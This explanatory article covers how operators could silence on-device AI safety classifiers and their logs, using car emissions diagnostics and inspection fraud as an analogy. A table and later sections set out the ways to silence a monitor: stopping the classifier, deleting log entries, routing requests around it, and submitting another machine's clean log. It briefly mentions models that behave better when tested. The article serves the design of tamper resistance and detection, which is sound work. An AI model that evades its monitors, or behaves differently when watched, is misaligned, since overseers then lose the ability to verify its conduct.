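# Preventing operators from silencing on-device safety monitors in deployed AI

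## What does it mean to silence a safety monitor on a machine the operator controls?

A safety monitor is software or hardware that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, warns or records when it finds something dangerous. Companies put monitors around AI models because training alone is not reliable enough. A model that has learned to refuse help with a weapon will sometimes give it when someone words the request cleverly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence backed by over 100 experts, says that a monitor that finds a problem can log it, filter the answer, flag unusual activity or shut down the whole system. It rates such mechanisms as often effective against accidents but imperfect against people who try to defeat them. Those ratings assume that the monitor is running, and whoever controls the underlying machine can keep it from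 running.

One common kind of monitor is a classifier, a second and usually much smaller model whose only job is to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Shieldstral takes in some context, the text to judge and a yes-or-no question, for instance whether the text promotes violence. It computes a raw score *y* for the answer "yes" and another, *n*, for "no", and turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

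score = e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*)

The person who installs the classifier writes the question and chooses the score above which the system blocks a request.

Three parties have a stake in whether this works. The developer builds the model, and the operator controls the machine that runs the model and its monitor. The verifier is an outside party that wants to know whether the monitor is working. It may be an auditor or a regulator, but quite often it is the developer, who wants to know whether a customer is following the license terms.

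### Where the monitor runs

When someone uses a chatbot over the internet, the developer is also the operator. The user's request goes to a data centre, where a monitor checks it, and only the answer comes back. The user can still try to fool the monitor with clever wording, and such attempts succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the user cannot stop the monitor or edit its log.

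OpenAI relied on this difference in February 2026, when it explained a contract to supply AI to the US Department of War for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) stresses that the models stay in the cloud, that OpenAI itself runs and updates the classifiers, and that it puts no models on edge devices, meaning machines in the field. It argues that this lets OpenAI check for itself whether the customer respects the contract's limits. OpenAI is defending its own deal and gives no figures on how much the classifiers catch, but a customer still cannot simply switch off a program on a computer that somebody else controls.

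All of this reverses once the model runs on the customer's machine. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two such models, acknowledges that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that businesses will in some cases have to rebuild the safeguards that come with its hosted service. Developers also cannot make anyone install a fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

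Running AI on phones and robots also shifts control from the developer to the operator, even where the developer publishes nothing. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), survey AI that runs on phones. They point out that the model now sits outside the boundary the developer controls, and that the user also decides what the camera and microphone feed into it. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, make a similar case for drones and medical sensors, which lack the layers of security around a data centre. They worry mainly about an enemy or a thief capturing a device, but a safety monitor's adversary may be the owner, who already has the device. Most computer security helps a machine's owner keep outsiders from meddling with it, whereas a safety monitor has to resist tampering by the person with the administrator's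 password.

Most of the difficulties appear in a simpler case than a drone, where a company licenses a model and runs it on its own server. A classifier on the server reads every request before the model does, blocks the dangerous ones and records each block in a log. The company is the operator. The verifier is the developer or a regulator, who learns what happened on the server mainly from that log.

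Companies already offer both AI models that run on customers' hardware and safety classifiers that customers run themselves. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes two versions of Google's Gemini models that run in customers' own data centres. One runs on the customer's hardware while Google manages the software over a connection. The other runs on hardware that Google supplies and is fully disconnected, which suits a government with secrets but means a remote verifier can't inspect anything until someone visits. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the Shieldstral classifier is self-hosted only, so the customer has to run it, either on its own machine or on a rented one. A company may have a legitimate reason to want its classifier removed. In *The safety penalty*, Cisco Talos, a security firm's research group, complains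 about filters that refuse to help analysts take malware apart during an attack.

### The same problem in cars

Cars sold in the United States since the 1996 model year carry on-board diagnostics (OBD), a computer system that tests the car's own emission controls. When it finds a fault, it stores a trouble code, a short record of what went wrong, and lights the "check engine" lamp. Many states also require periodic inspections, in which an inspector at a licensed station plugs a reader into a port under the dashboard and the car's computer transmits the state of the lamp, the stored codes and the progress of its self-tests. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On-Board Diagnostic Test Reference* (2015, revised many times since) sets out what counts as a failure. A car fails if the lamp is lit while the engine runs, or if the lamp stays dark when the driver turns the key without starting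 the engine, as it would if someone had removed the bulb. A car normally also fails if it does not communicate with the reader, but since March 2026 California has skipped the test on all 2026 and 2027 models because its certified readers cannot yet handle their newer protocol.

The car's diagnostics are the monitor, the driver is the operator, and the state is the verifier. A driver with a faulty car faces a repair bill, so they have a reason to want the monitor to find nothing. They can make that happen in four ways, each with a counterpart on the company server.

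| Way of silencing | On a car | On the company server | Does the classifier still block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the monitor off | A shop loads software that disables the diagnostics | The company stops the classifier and keeps the model running | No |
| Wipe the record | The driver clears the trouble codes before the inspection | The company deletes log entries before the verifier reads them | Yes |
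| Cut off the inputs | An add-on part keeps the true sensor reading from the diagnostics | Some requests reach the model without passing the classifier | Not for those requests |
| Substitute false reports | A garage plugs its reader into another car or a simulator ("clean plugging") | The company hands over an invented log, or one from another machine | Depends on what the false log covers up |

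Wiping the record is the mildest of these in one respect, since the classifier has already blocked the request, but the verifier won't learn that, for example, somebody asked forty times for something dangerous. Switching off the monitor or cutting off its inputs removes the protection itself. A verifier who has only the log cannot distinguish this from good behaviour, because the log is also empty when a company's staff never ask for anything dangerous.

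Car diagnostics handle part of this problem. A driver gains little by unplugging an exhaust sensor, because the diagnostics treat a dead circuit as a fault and store a code for it. This is why people sell parts that imitate a working sensor. A classifier that receives no requests triggers no such alarm unless its designer has added one.

A "defeat device" is hardware or software that disables a car's emission controls or their diagnostics. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI models that detect a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in the laboratory. That problem is separate from silencing a monitor. It lies in the model's behavior, which may be unintended, whereas silencing is something a person does to the monitor around a model that may behave the same way all the time.

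### Three levels of attacker

How hard it is to silence a monitor depends on what the operator can reach. At the settings level, the operator can use only the options the software offers, such as loosening a threshold, changing the policy question, or turning off logging. At the software level, the operator controls everything that runs on the machine, including the operating system, and can replace the classifier with a program that approves every request. At the laboratory level, the operator has physical access to the hardware and instruments that can recover secret keys from a chip's power consumption, disrupt its calculations with voltage glitches, or probe the circuits inside its package.

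Oesch and colleagues divide the same range of access into four profiles. The first attacker only chooses inputs and observes outputs, as any ordinary user does. The second controls the software, the third possesses the device, and the fourth has a full laboratory. They also ask that any claim of security state the attacker's budget in queries, time, equipment and captured devices, which is good practice because the claim means very little without it.

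Operators start with different levels of access. A phone's owner usually starts at the settings level, because the manufacturer has locked the operating system. A driver with a scan tool starts at about the same level but can buy software-level tampering from a shop. The company in the running example has software-level access from the first day, because its own staff administer the server. It also owns the hardware, but it doesn't have a laboratory.

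Once one programmer has written software that disables a monitor, others can copy it for nothing and use it without any skill. Physical attacks don't spread this way, because each chip must be edited or probed individually. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and nation-states, and expects the firms to rely mostly on software, either altering a chip's built-in code where the checks on it are weak or exploiting flaws in how it validates a licence. This is an engineer's judgment and not a count of attacks, but the economics behind it are hard to dispute. A design that forces attackers to use a laboratory instead of software therefore achieves a great deal, even if a good laboratory can still defeat it.

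The levels overlap. Oesch and colleagues cite two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, in which researchers used a processor's own power-management controls to cause faults inside a protected area of the chip that even the operating system was not supposed to be able to read or change. Neither attack needed laboratory equipment. The results concern particular products of their time, but they are a reason not to take a manufacturer's security boundary on trust.

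### Preventing tampering, revealing it and reacting to it

Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, while tamper evidence allows it but leaves a trace that a verifier can find. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) illustrates resistance with a bank safe and epoxy-coated circuit boards, and evidence with seals that can't be restored once broken. It adds a category for devices that detect tampering as it happens and respond, typically by erasing secret keys.

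The company server could have any of these. Protected hardware that keeps the classifier out of the administrator's reach provides resistance. A log that makes missing entries detectable provides evidence, and so does attestation, a signed report from protected hardware about which software is running. If the server erases the key to the model's weights when somebody opens the case, that is a response. Cars rely heavily on evidence. A readiness monitor shows when the self-tests have not finished since someone last cleared the codes, and a permanent code stays in memory until the car's own test passes.

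Automatic responses depend on sensors that can tell an attack from normal operation. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested a pair of antennas inside a desktop computer that detect an intruding object by changes in the radio echoes within the case. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through the lid at 250 positions. The researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough that the untouched machine never triggered it. With a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the system detected every insertion. But a signal that wide can interfere with other users of the radio spectrum, and when the researchers narrowed it to 20 megahertz, the system missed 77.2 percent of insertions. Adding an adjustable reflecting panel inside the case reduced the misses to between 36 and 70 percent, depending on the panel's setting. A lower threshold would catch more needles, but it would also cause machines to erase their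 keys because a fan changed speed. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could also set off the alarm deliberately to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

Specialists disagree about how far to go in preventing tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers evidence of tampering a worthwhile design goal, but says hardware should ideally prevent every attack because inspections can only be so thorough. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for facilities that hold valuable model weights, demands comprehensive tamper protection for AI chips because sensitive data must be unencrypted inside a chip while the chip computes. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard, and that circumvention must instead cost firms and private groups more than compliance does. Attacks by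 states must, in Ansari's view, leave evidence that can be found later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies what countries do with nuclear material without being able to stop them physically.

Much of this disagreement depends on who the operator is and how bad a single failure would be. A trace is useful only if a verifier looks for it and can act on it. The company with the server can be found and could lose its licence, so the risk of discovery may deter it from silencing the classifier. A gang running a stolen copy of the same model has no licence to lose and will never be inspected. Evidence also arrives only after the tampering. A log that exposes the tampering a month later is good enough if the classifier mostly stops rude or embarrassing answers, but not if one unblocked answer could help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, the extra burden of tamper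 resistance is easier to justify.

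## How did drivers clear fault codes, and what made the clearing visible?

Of the four ways to silence a car's diagnostics, erasing the stored fault codes takes the least skill. A 2012 petrol car, for example, might have a cracked hose in its evaporative system, which keeps fuel vapour from escaping into the air. The first time the car's computer detects the leak, it stores only a provisional code, since a single bad reading can be a fluke. If it detects the leak again, it stores a confirmed trouble code and lights the "check engine" lamp, and from then on the car will fail its inspection. The driver can pay for a repair, or erase the code and try to pass the inspection before the computer finds the leak again.

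Erasing a code is easy because mechanics need to do it after a repair. It can be done with a handheld scan tool or by disconnecting the battery. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, a Q&A for California motorists, says that people sometimes use these methods to hide a fault, and that some of their cars then pass inspection.

### Readiness monitors and the tests an inspection excuses

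Clearing the code also resets the readiness monitors, the flags that show which self-tests the computer has finished. If the owner cleared the code an hour ago, the car reports no faults, but it also reports several unfinished tests, and the inspector can fail it for those.

The owner has to drive the car to get the flags back, and the computer runs each test only under certain conditions. Most cars need a fuel tank between a quarter and three-quarters full and a cold start after about eight hours parked, according to Clean Air Force's *Motorists*, a guide from Georgia's inspection programme. The evaporative test has some of the strictest requirements. Coburn (2018), in *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, a presentation by an engineer at the California Bureau, lists the warm-up, outside temperature, fuel level and elevation among the conditions that can delay it.

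If inspections had insisted on every flag, clearing the code would have gained the driver very little. But regulators worried about honest owners. As the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Notice of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2024) explains, both the state's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency feared that some cars could not finish all their tests within a reasonable time after a repair, which would leave the owner unable to register the car. So inspections excused some unfinished tests. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* preserves an early version of the rule, which allowed two incomplete monitors on 1996–2000 models and one on anything newer. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair has since narrowed the allowance:

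| Fuel | Model years | Monitors that may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 1996–1999 | Any one |
| Petrol | 2000 and newer | Evaporative system only |
| Diesel | 1998–2006 | None |
| Diesel | 2007 and newer | Particulate filter and one type of catalyst (any two monitors until July 2023) |

Who chooses the excused tests matters more than how many are excused. Under a rule that excuses any one test, the owner of a car with a ruined catalyst can bring it in for inspection when only the catalyst test is unfinished. A rule that names the excused test removes that choice, but cars can still pass with faults in the named system, which on newer petrol cars is the evaporative system. The 2012 car can pass with its leak undetected as soon as its other tests have finished, which Coburn calls a loophole.

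For years, until July 2023, inspections excused any two tests on diesels, although the regulation that Coburn quotes excused only the particulate filter test on 2007 and newer models. Before tightening this, the Bureau of Automotive Repair looked at diesels that had restarted at least 15 times and covered at least 200 miles since their last reset. Most of them could reasonably meet the stricter standard, according to the Bureau's *BAR Implements Updated Diesel Smog Check Standards*. This is a sensible way to set such a limit because it is based on how cars perform in ordinary use instead of on their makers' promises.

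### Counting the miles since the last clear

Newer cars also keep two counters, one for miles and one for warm-up cycles, that reset to zero when somebody clears the codes. A warm-up cycle is a drive in which the coolant heats up by at least 40°F (22°C) and reaches at least 160°F (71°C), so restarting a hot engine in the station's car park doesn't add to the count. Coburn says that most diesels have had the counters since the 2006 model year and most petrol cars since about 2007 or 2008.

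An inspector who sees that a car has gone only 12 miles and one warm-up cycle since its codes were cleared knows that its clean record is almost worthless as evidence, but can't tell why somebody cleared them. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Ready or Not*, a guide for drivers, lists engine repairs, a flat battery and fitting a radio or alarm as ordinary reasons to disconnect a battery, which can clear the codes. The California Air Resources Board's *OBD Readiness Criteria*, written for truck owners, adds a badly installed kill switch that cuts power to the diagnostics.

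Many cars have their codes cleared shortly before inspection. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Report* for 2024 found that 14.69 percent of cars that passed had travelled no more than about 800 miles, a month's average driving, since their codes were last cleared. Another 10.35 percent had their codes cleared one to three months before the test. The monthly rate of clearing was therefore nearly three times as high in the final month as in the two before it, so the approaching inspection plainly prompts people to act. Oregon treats all of these clears as repairs and estimates that over 28 percent of cars would have failed without them. That assumption is too generous, because the counter reads the same whether someone replaced a hose, installed a radio or tried to hide a leak.

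There is better evidence that many of the repairs are real. *Analysis of Evaporative and Exhaust-Related On-Board Diagnostic (OBD) Readiness Monitors...* (Sabisch, Weatherby and colleagues, 2018) compared inspection records with roadside checks of the same cars in one state. Trouble codes at the roadside became less common around the time of a car's inspection, which could be due to either repairs or clearing. But failures in a roadside exhaust test also became less common, and clearing codes doesn't clean the exhaust. Sabisch and colleagues present this only as a possible effect of inspections. The data don't show what share of owners cheated, but they count against the view that drivers mostly just clear codes.

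### A code that the driver cannot erase

Flags and counters show that somebody wiped the record, while permanent codes preserve what was in it. California's Air Resources Board, which sets the requirements for car diagnostics, proposed further requirements for storing and erasing permanent codes in its *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Technical Status and Proposed Revisions* (2006). They were part of a package meant partly to make the diagnostics more useful at inspections. Manufacturers phased the codes in between the 2010 and 2012 model years.

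A permanent code has the same content as the ordinary trouble code, but it is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, and a scan tool can't clear it. Only the diagnostic system can erase it, and Coburn sets out two conditions that must both be met. The system must have stopped commanding the lamp to light, and the self-test for that fault must have run to the end without finding anything. Taking the bulb out of the dashboard doesn't meet the first condition, because the system is still commanding the lamp to light.

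If the driver of the 2012 car clears the codes, the ordinary code disappears and the lamp goes off. The evaporative test is then unfinished, which the inspection allows. But the permanent code stays until the computer has tested the evaporative system and found no leak. The driver therefore no longer controls when the record disappears, whereas the administrator of an AI server ordinarily has that control over a log.

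California inspections did not check for permanent codes until July 1, 2019. Since then, a car of model year 2010 or newer has failed if it has a permanent code stored, whether or not the lamp is lit. The inspection skips this check for some 2010 models that don't support permanent codes.

As an exception, the inspection ignores a permanent code once the car has both completed at least 15 warm-up cycles and travelled at least 200 miles since the last clear. An owner who starts the engine cold twice a day would complete the warm-ups in about a week, and the Bureau says most cars finish their self-tests well before then. It made the exception for people who are trying to comply but can't get a particular test to finish. Coburn's list of obstacles to the new rule includes permanent codes that clear late or never clear. Without some limit, a driver who had replaced the hose could keep failing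 because of a fault in the manufacturer's software.

Air Resources Board officials defend a similar exception for trucks by arguing that, after enough driving, the self-test will have either relit the lamp or erased the code. That is right if the test has run. After 200 miles of short trips in hot weather, the evaporative test may well not have run, in which case the car passes with both the leak and the permanent code. The exception is still a worthwhile obstacle, though a surmountable one, because a cheat must drive for a week or more instead of passing immediately, and the computer may find the leak again in that time.

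The California Bureau of Automotive Repair makes exceptions for some models. It keeps a list of cars whose permanent codes don't clear properly, and its inspection software ignores those codes while manufacturers work on a remedy. In January 2024 it added many Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram models, most of them from 2010 to 2015. A longer list covers readiness monitors. On certain Chevrolet S-10 pickups from 2000 to 2002 that can run on ethanol, the computer disables several self-tests when the fuel contains too much ethanol, so the inspection ignores all 11 monitors. Some BMWs from the same period could not finish their oxygen sensor test until a dealer had reprogrammed them. These exceptions spare honest owners a failure they could do nothing about, but owners of listed cars can also learn from them which faults an inspection is likely to miss.

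### How many cars did the permanent codes catch?

Before the rule took effect, Coburn estimated how much difference it would make. The analysis covered 301,399 first inspections of petrol cars from model year 2010 onwards, all from January and February 2018. Of these cars, 10,670 failed under the old rules, or 3.5 percent. Coburn then searched the 290,729 passes for cars with an unfinished evaporative test, a permanent code for an evaporative fault, and fewer than 15 warm-up cycles or 200 miles since the last clear. There were 547. Failing them as well would have raised the failure rate to 3.7 percent:

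(10,670 + 547) / 301,399 ≈ 0.037

Coburn found permanent evaporative codes in about one passing car in 530, but some of the owners may have just fixed a leak and not yet driven far enough for the code to clear. The count also leaves out cars with permanent codes only for other faults, cars whose drivers had waited out the 15 warm-ups and 200 miles, and cars too old to store permanent codes, which are also the most likely to break down. Only the 2010 to 2012 cars in the sample were yet due for the regular inspection every two years. No search of this kind can find a car whose inspector submitted another vehicle's data. A parallel count for diesels found 108 passes with permanent codes among 31,117 tests over three months, enough to raise their failure rate from 6.0 to 6.3 percent.

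The Bureau of Automotive Repair therefore told motorists to expect a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in the failure rate, but the actual rise was much bigger. According to the Bureau's follow-up, also titled *Permanent Diagnostic Trouble Codes*, 3,124 vehicles that would have passed under the old rules failed in July 2019, the first month. The failure rate for 2010 and newer models rose from 4.2 to 5.6 percent. Coburn had expected about 275 extra failures a month among petrol cars, and there are far too few diesels to account for the difference.

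The narrow search is probably a large part of the explanation, since under the final rule a car fails for any permanent code. California doesn't check whether petrol cars have finished their tests for misfires, fuel-system faults and general component faults, so a car could pass the readiness check and still fail for a permanent code from one of those tests. The cars were also a year and a half older, and Coburn had predicted that the effect would grow with age. But the Bureau doesn't say how many of the 3,124 vehicles had codes outside the evaporative system, and the most common codes on petrol cars were for evaporative leaks. On hybrids, the most common code meant that the battery pack needed replacing.

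All 3,124 vehicles had a recent clear on record. In September the Bureau looked up what had become of them:

| Outcome by September 2019 | Vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after the car erased its own permanent code | 1,974 | 63.2% |
| Passed with the code still stored, under the 15/200 exception | 411 | 13.2% |
| Failed again | 225 | 7.2% |
| No further inspection | 514 | 16.5% |

The 1,974 are the rule's clearest success, because each of those cars had to pass its own self-test before the code disappeared. Some of their owners presumably paid for a repair only after failing. Others had already made the repair and just needed to drive more, so the rule caused them a delay and a second visit. The figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of cheating. The 411 are harder to judge. Those cars may have been sound but still had a code that hadn't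 cleared, or they may have had a leak that the computer had not yet tested for.

### Why heavy trucks take longer

The California Air Resources Board's *Clean Truck Check OBD Testing Background* reports, based on data submitted by truck owners, that a heavy diesel truck needs dozens of warm-up cycles, thousands of miles and hundreds of hours of running before all its monitors are ready. This is largely because of the equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Coburn, writing about lighter diesels, explains that this equipment's self-tests often take longer to run and that several depend on regeneration, when the particulate filter burns off collected soot. Heavy trucks have the same kinds of equipment.

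A limit of 15 warm-ups and 200 miles would therefore be far too low to show that a truck had finished testing itself. But regulators could hardly keep a truck off the road for thousands of miles' worth of work, and they chose even looser thresholds. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Clean Truck Check*, a truck counts as ready if it has completed 5 warm-up cycles, 200 miles or 400 minutes of running, or if no more than two of its monitors are incomplete. A permanent code does not count against a truck after 15 warm-ups, 400 miles or 800 minutes, or if no more than one monitor is incomplete.

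A car must meet both of its conditions, but a truck needs to meet only one of four, and a long-haul driver can cover 400 miles in a day. The last condition is also weak, because the one incomplete monitor may be the one for the system that set the permanent code. Air Resources Board officials say they will tighten the thresholds as owners get used to the programme. They also report that most trucks already have every monitor ready when tested, which suggests that a stricter rule would inconvenience relatively few owners. For now, they advise owners to avoid clearing codes if they can.

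### The stricter rule of October 2025 and its cost to honest owners

California's regulations now close the gap for cars, but inspections have changed very little. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Order of Adoption*, which took effect on October 1, 2025, removes the allowances by model year, so a petrol car from 1996 onwards or a diesel from 1998 onwards fails if any readiness monitor is incomplete. However, the Bureau's *New OBD readiness monitor regulations explained* says that the old pass criteria stay in use while the Bureau collects data, that it will tighten them only where the data show that cars can reasonably finish the test, and that for some vehicles they may never change. The Bureau's inspection reference, revised in March 2026, still excuses the evaporative test on petrol cars from 2000 onwards, so detecting the fault in the 2012 car with the cracked hose still depends on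 its permanent code.

The caution is partly a response to the burden strict rules place on people who have done nothing wrong. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Final Statement of Reasons* prints ten public comments on the proposal, most of them hostile. The owner of a 2002 Chevrolet pickup had replaced the fuel cap, reset the diagnostics and waited about three weeks for every monitor to be ready. A man who runs an inspection and repair shop wrote that some tests on one diesel van take thousands of miles to complete, and that shops would have to either charge for the extra hours or absorb the cost. An inspector who tests at least 100 cars a month said that 90 percent of them arrive with the evaporative test unfinished, and predicted that thousands of people would drive around just to complete it.

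The Bureau responded that over 90 percent of vehicles in roadside inspections in 2023 and 2024 had all their monitors set, nearly the opposite of the inspector's figure, even though these inspections select a disproportionate share of old cars. Sabisch and colleagues found that 90 to 95 percent of cars in inspection records from four states had the evaporative monitor ready, although readiness fell as cars aged. The inspector's customers therefore seem unusual. The Bureau adds that two weeks of normal driving is enough to set the monitors in most properly working cars.

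These figures don't fully meet the objection, because most cars at the roadside have not just had a repair or a new battery, and the rule would delay the owners of cars that have. The Bureau's "safety valve" for these owners is the Referee, a state service for difficult cases. Owners can bring in a car that won't finish its tests, and the Referee works with the manufacturer to find out whether it is broken or badly designed. In the past, the cause was usually a broken car or unusual driving, such as never going more than two miles at a time, which kept the engine from warming up. Owners can also get a temporary permit to keep driving, and those on low incomes can get help with repair costs. One commenter warned that the Referee could not handle all the cars that would fail, and the Bureau's reply gives no figure for how many it can take.

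The Specialty Equipment Market Association, which represents makers of aftermarket car parts, objected that the Bureau had not studied how much pollution the stricter rule would prevent, and had written a rule covering nearly every car while promising to apply it selectively. The Bureau replied that it needed no such study, because the diagnostics were always meant to work with every test complete and the old allowances were only a way of phasing them in. That is a fair account of the history, but it doesn't show how much pollution the rule would prevent. The association also pointed out that manufacturers must keep readiness monitors working for seven years, but regular inspections begin in the eighth, so an owner could have to pay for the manufacturer's mistake. The Bureau called this "potentially valid" and suggested taking it up with the legislature.

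## How was the inspection itself evaded, and how was that found out?

The state receives data from readiness monitors, counters and permanent codes through one cable, and the inspector decides what to plug it into. An inspector who wants to pass a failing car can plug the cable into a healthy car instead, or into a simulator, an electronic device that sends the data a healthy car would. This is called clean plugging. Permanent codes don't prevent it, because they are stored in the failing car, which nobody reads.

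This kind of fraud is older than on-board diagnostics. California stations still measure the exhaust of cars built before 2000, and a dishonest inspector can take the sample from another car. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) describes clean plugging as the same practice, with data taken from another car instead of exhaust. It also describes how some owners avoid inspection altogether by falsely telling the Department of Motor Vehicles that their car no longer runs on petrol or diesel, or that it is kept in an area with cleaner air and no regular inspections. The Bureau says it has greatly reduced this second kind of evasion by exchanging data directly with the Department.

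### Why the port can't identify the car

Besides connecting the reader, the inspector scans the car's identification number from a bar code and looks over the emission parts. The reader collects data for a minute or two, and the station's computer sends them over the internet to a state database. *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Trung D. Tran* (2021), a Bureau of Automotive Repair disciplinary decision about a station in Hawthorne, describes three items in the data that help identify the car. Most cars transmit their identification number electronically, and each model uses a particular communication protocol and reports a characteristic number of data points, such as coolant temperature and fuel mixture. For example, a 2006 Honda Accord reports 21 data points and a 2007 Honda Pilot reports 24.

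None of this is secret, because anyone can read the identification number through the windscreen, and anyone who has plugged a reader into the same model can learn the rest. A car could prove its identity if its computer signed its answers with a secret key, but the inspection doesn't use such signatures. A simulator can even copy the checksum of the car's software. The company with the server could exploit the same weakness by sending the developer a genuine log from a second machine, on which the classifier runs properly and nobody asks for anything dangerous.

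Inspectors also have a reason to cheat. According to the Hawthorne decision, an ordinary inspection costs $35 to $80, while a customer typically pays $100 to $300 for a clean plug. The customer's car may be stolen, beyond repair, or somewhere else that day. California relies on more than 8,000 privately owned stations, so drivers choose and pay the inspectors who are supposed to catch their violations.

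### The OBDNator

Prosecutors describe the most sophisticated simulator on record in an unproven case. *12 Members of Smog Inspection Cheating Ring Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, April 2024) announced charges against 12 people over a device called the OBDNator. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used it between October 2015 and March 2024 to pass polluting cars across California. One defendant, who owned several stations, allegedly designed the device and sold it for as much as $18,000. A station charging $200 per pass would take in $18,000 from 90 false inspections, and the average California station performed about 1,500 inspections in 2025.

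The OBDNator allegedly sent the right identification number and passing answers in the exact format that a car of the same make, model and year would use. To do this, the defendants kept a collection of "clean" profiles from other vehicles. The latest version could pass a car that was not at the station. Some defendants also allegedly ran classes on using the device and traded advice in chat groups about avoiding detection.

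Careless users often left "tells" in the data that the Bureau of Automotive Repair could spot, but prosecutors concede that it sometimes could not detect skilled users with the latest software. In roughly the six months before the indictment, the Bureau detected cheating devices in more than 0.5 percent of all inspections. At the 2025 rate of about 12 million inspections a year, that would be about 30,000 inspections in six months, and prosecutors think the true number was probably higher. In *Federal Prosecutors Indict Participants in Smog Check Inspection Scheme*, the Bureau said it was unclear how many vehicles the alleged scheme involved.

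Half a percent is significant here because the cars in question are not a random sample. The owners of the dirtiest cars have the most reason to pay for a false pass, and the prosecutors cite state research attributing about 42 percent of hydrocarbon emissions from cars and other light vehicles to the dirtiest 1 percent of them.

All 12 defendants faced a conspiracy charge, and eight also faced charges of making false statements under the Clean Air Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin April 2024 Week 1* (2024) gives the case number as 2:24-CR-00071. No public record of a plea, verdict or dismissal is readily available, so the account above remains an allegation.

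Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB (2023), reported that a licensed inspector pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Air Act after attaching a simulator to the testing system and performing thousands of fraudulent tests around Atlanta. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026) still listed an emissions-testing case, from Arizona, in June 2026. But the following month President Trump pardoned nine people with Clean Air Act convictions, according to *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026).

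### Fingerprints and blocked certificates

California had no way to add proof of identity to millions of existing cars, so it looked for inspection data that didn't fit the car. A 2010 law allowed the Bureau of Automotive Repair to withhold a certificate when a car's data differed too much from what the Bureau expected, and it began doing so in February 2017. The Bureau's *Certificate Blocking* explains that it builds a "vehicle fingerprint" from inspections of similar vehicles across the state and compares each new inspection with the fingerprint in real time. The Bureau also monitors stations with a pattern of irregular data. When one of those stations submits another irregular inspection, the system refuses the certificate and the driver's report shows a "Data Fail".

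The owner then has to take the car to the Referee, the state service that also handles cars that don't finish their self-tests. The failure appears in the car's online test history, where a buyer can see it. Once the Referee has certified the car, the owner can go back to an ordinary station for the next inspection.

Because blocking applies only at monitored stations, an honest driver whose car behaves oddly usually won't be blocked. But a station with a clean history can presumably issue some false passes before the Bureau starts blocking them. A more serious limitation is that the fingerprint identifies a type of car, not an individual one. A crude simulator that gives the same answers for every model is easy to spot, but one with a stored profile for each model, as the OBDNator allegedly had, looks like the car it is imitating. An AI developer with many licensees could similarly compare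 their logs and notice a server that reports far fewer blocks than its peers, but would miss a company that had copied a typical customer's log.

Even so, the method has caught many people. In April 2018 the Bureau of Automotive Repair sent investigators to about 200 stations that its database had flagged, a sweep that its *Statewide Sting Targets Smog Check Defeat Devices* (2018) calls Operation Doorstop. By the time the Bureau wrote its account of certificate blocking, it had blocked certificates at about 500 stations and filed about 500 cases over clean plugging.

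The 2026 performance report counts all the cases that the Bureau of Automotive Repair built from inspection data alone, without undercover cars or surveillance. Between 2016 and 2025 the Bureau filed 1,534 of them, and over the same years such cases led to 1,356 revocations, 139 suspensions and 258 probations. The penalties outnumber the filings even though some cases are still pending. One case can evidently produce several penalties, so these figures don't show that 88 percent of cases ended in revocation. Filings peaked at 555 in 2017 and fell to 115 in 2025. The Bureau warns against taking this as a decline in fraud, since there are fewer stations now and the cases have become harder to build.

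### What unusual data can prove about an inspector

The Hawthorne case began when a Bureau specialist noticed odd entries in the database. Between January and August 2020, one inspector at the station had passed 13 cars that did not transmit an identification number, although similar cars do. All 13 also reported the wrong number of data points, either 15 or 16, even though the cars ranged from a Toyota Camry to a Jaguar.

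In the most striking case, a 2007 Honda Pilot failed inspection on December 21, 2019, because its "check engine" lamp was lit. During that test it transmitted its identification number and 24 data points. Five weeks later the same inspector passed it, with no identification number and only 16 data points transmitted.

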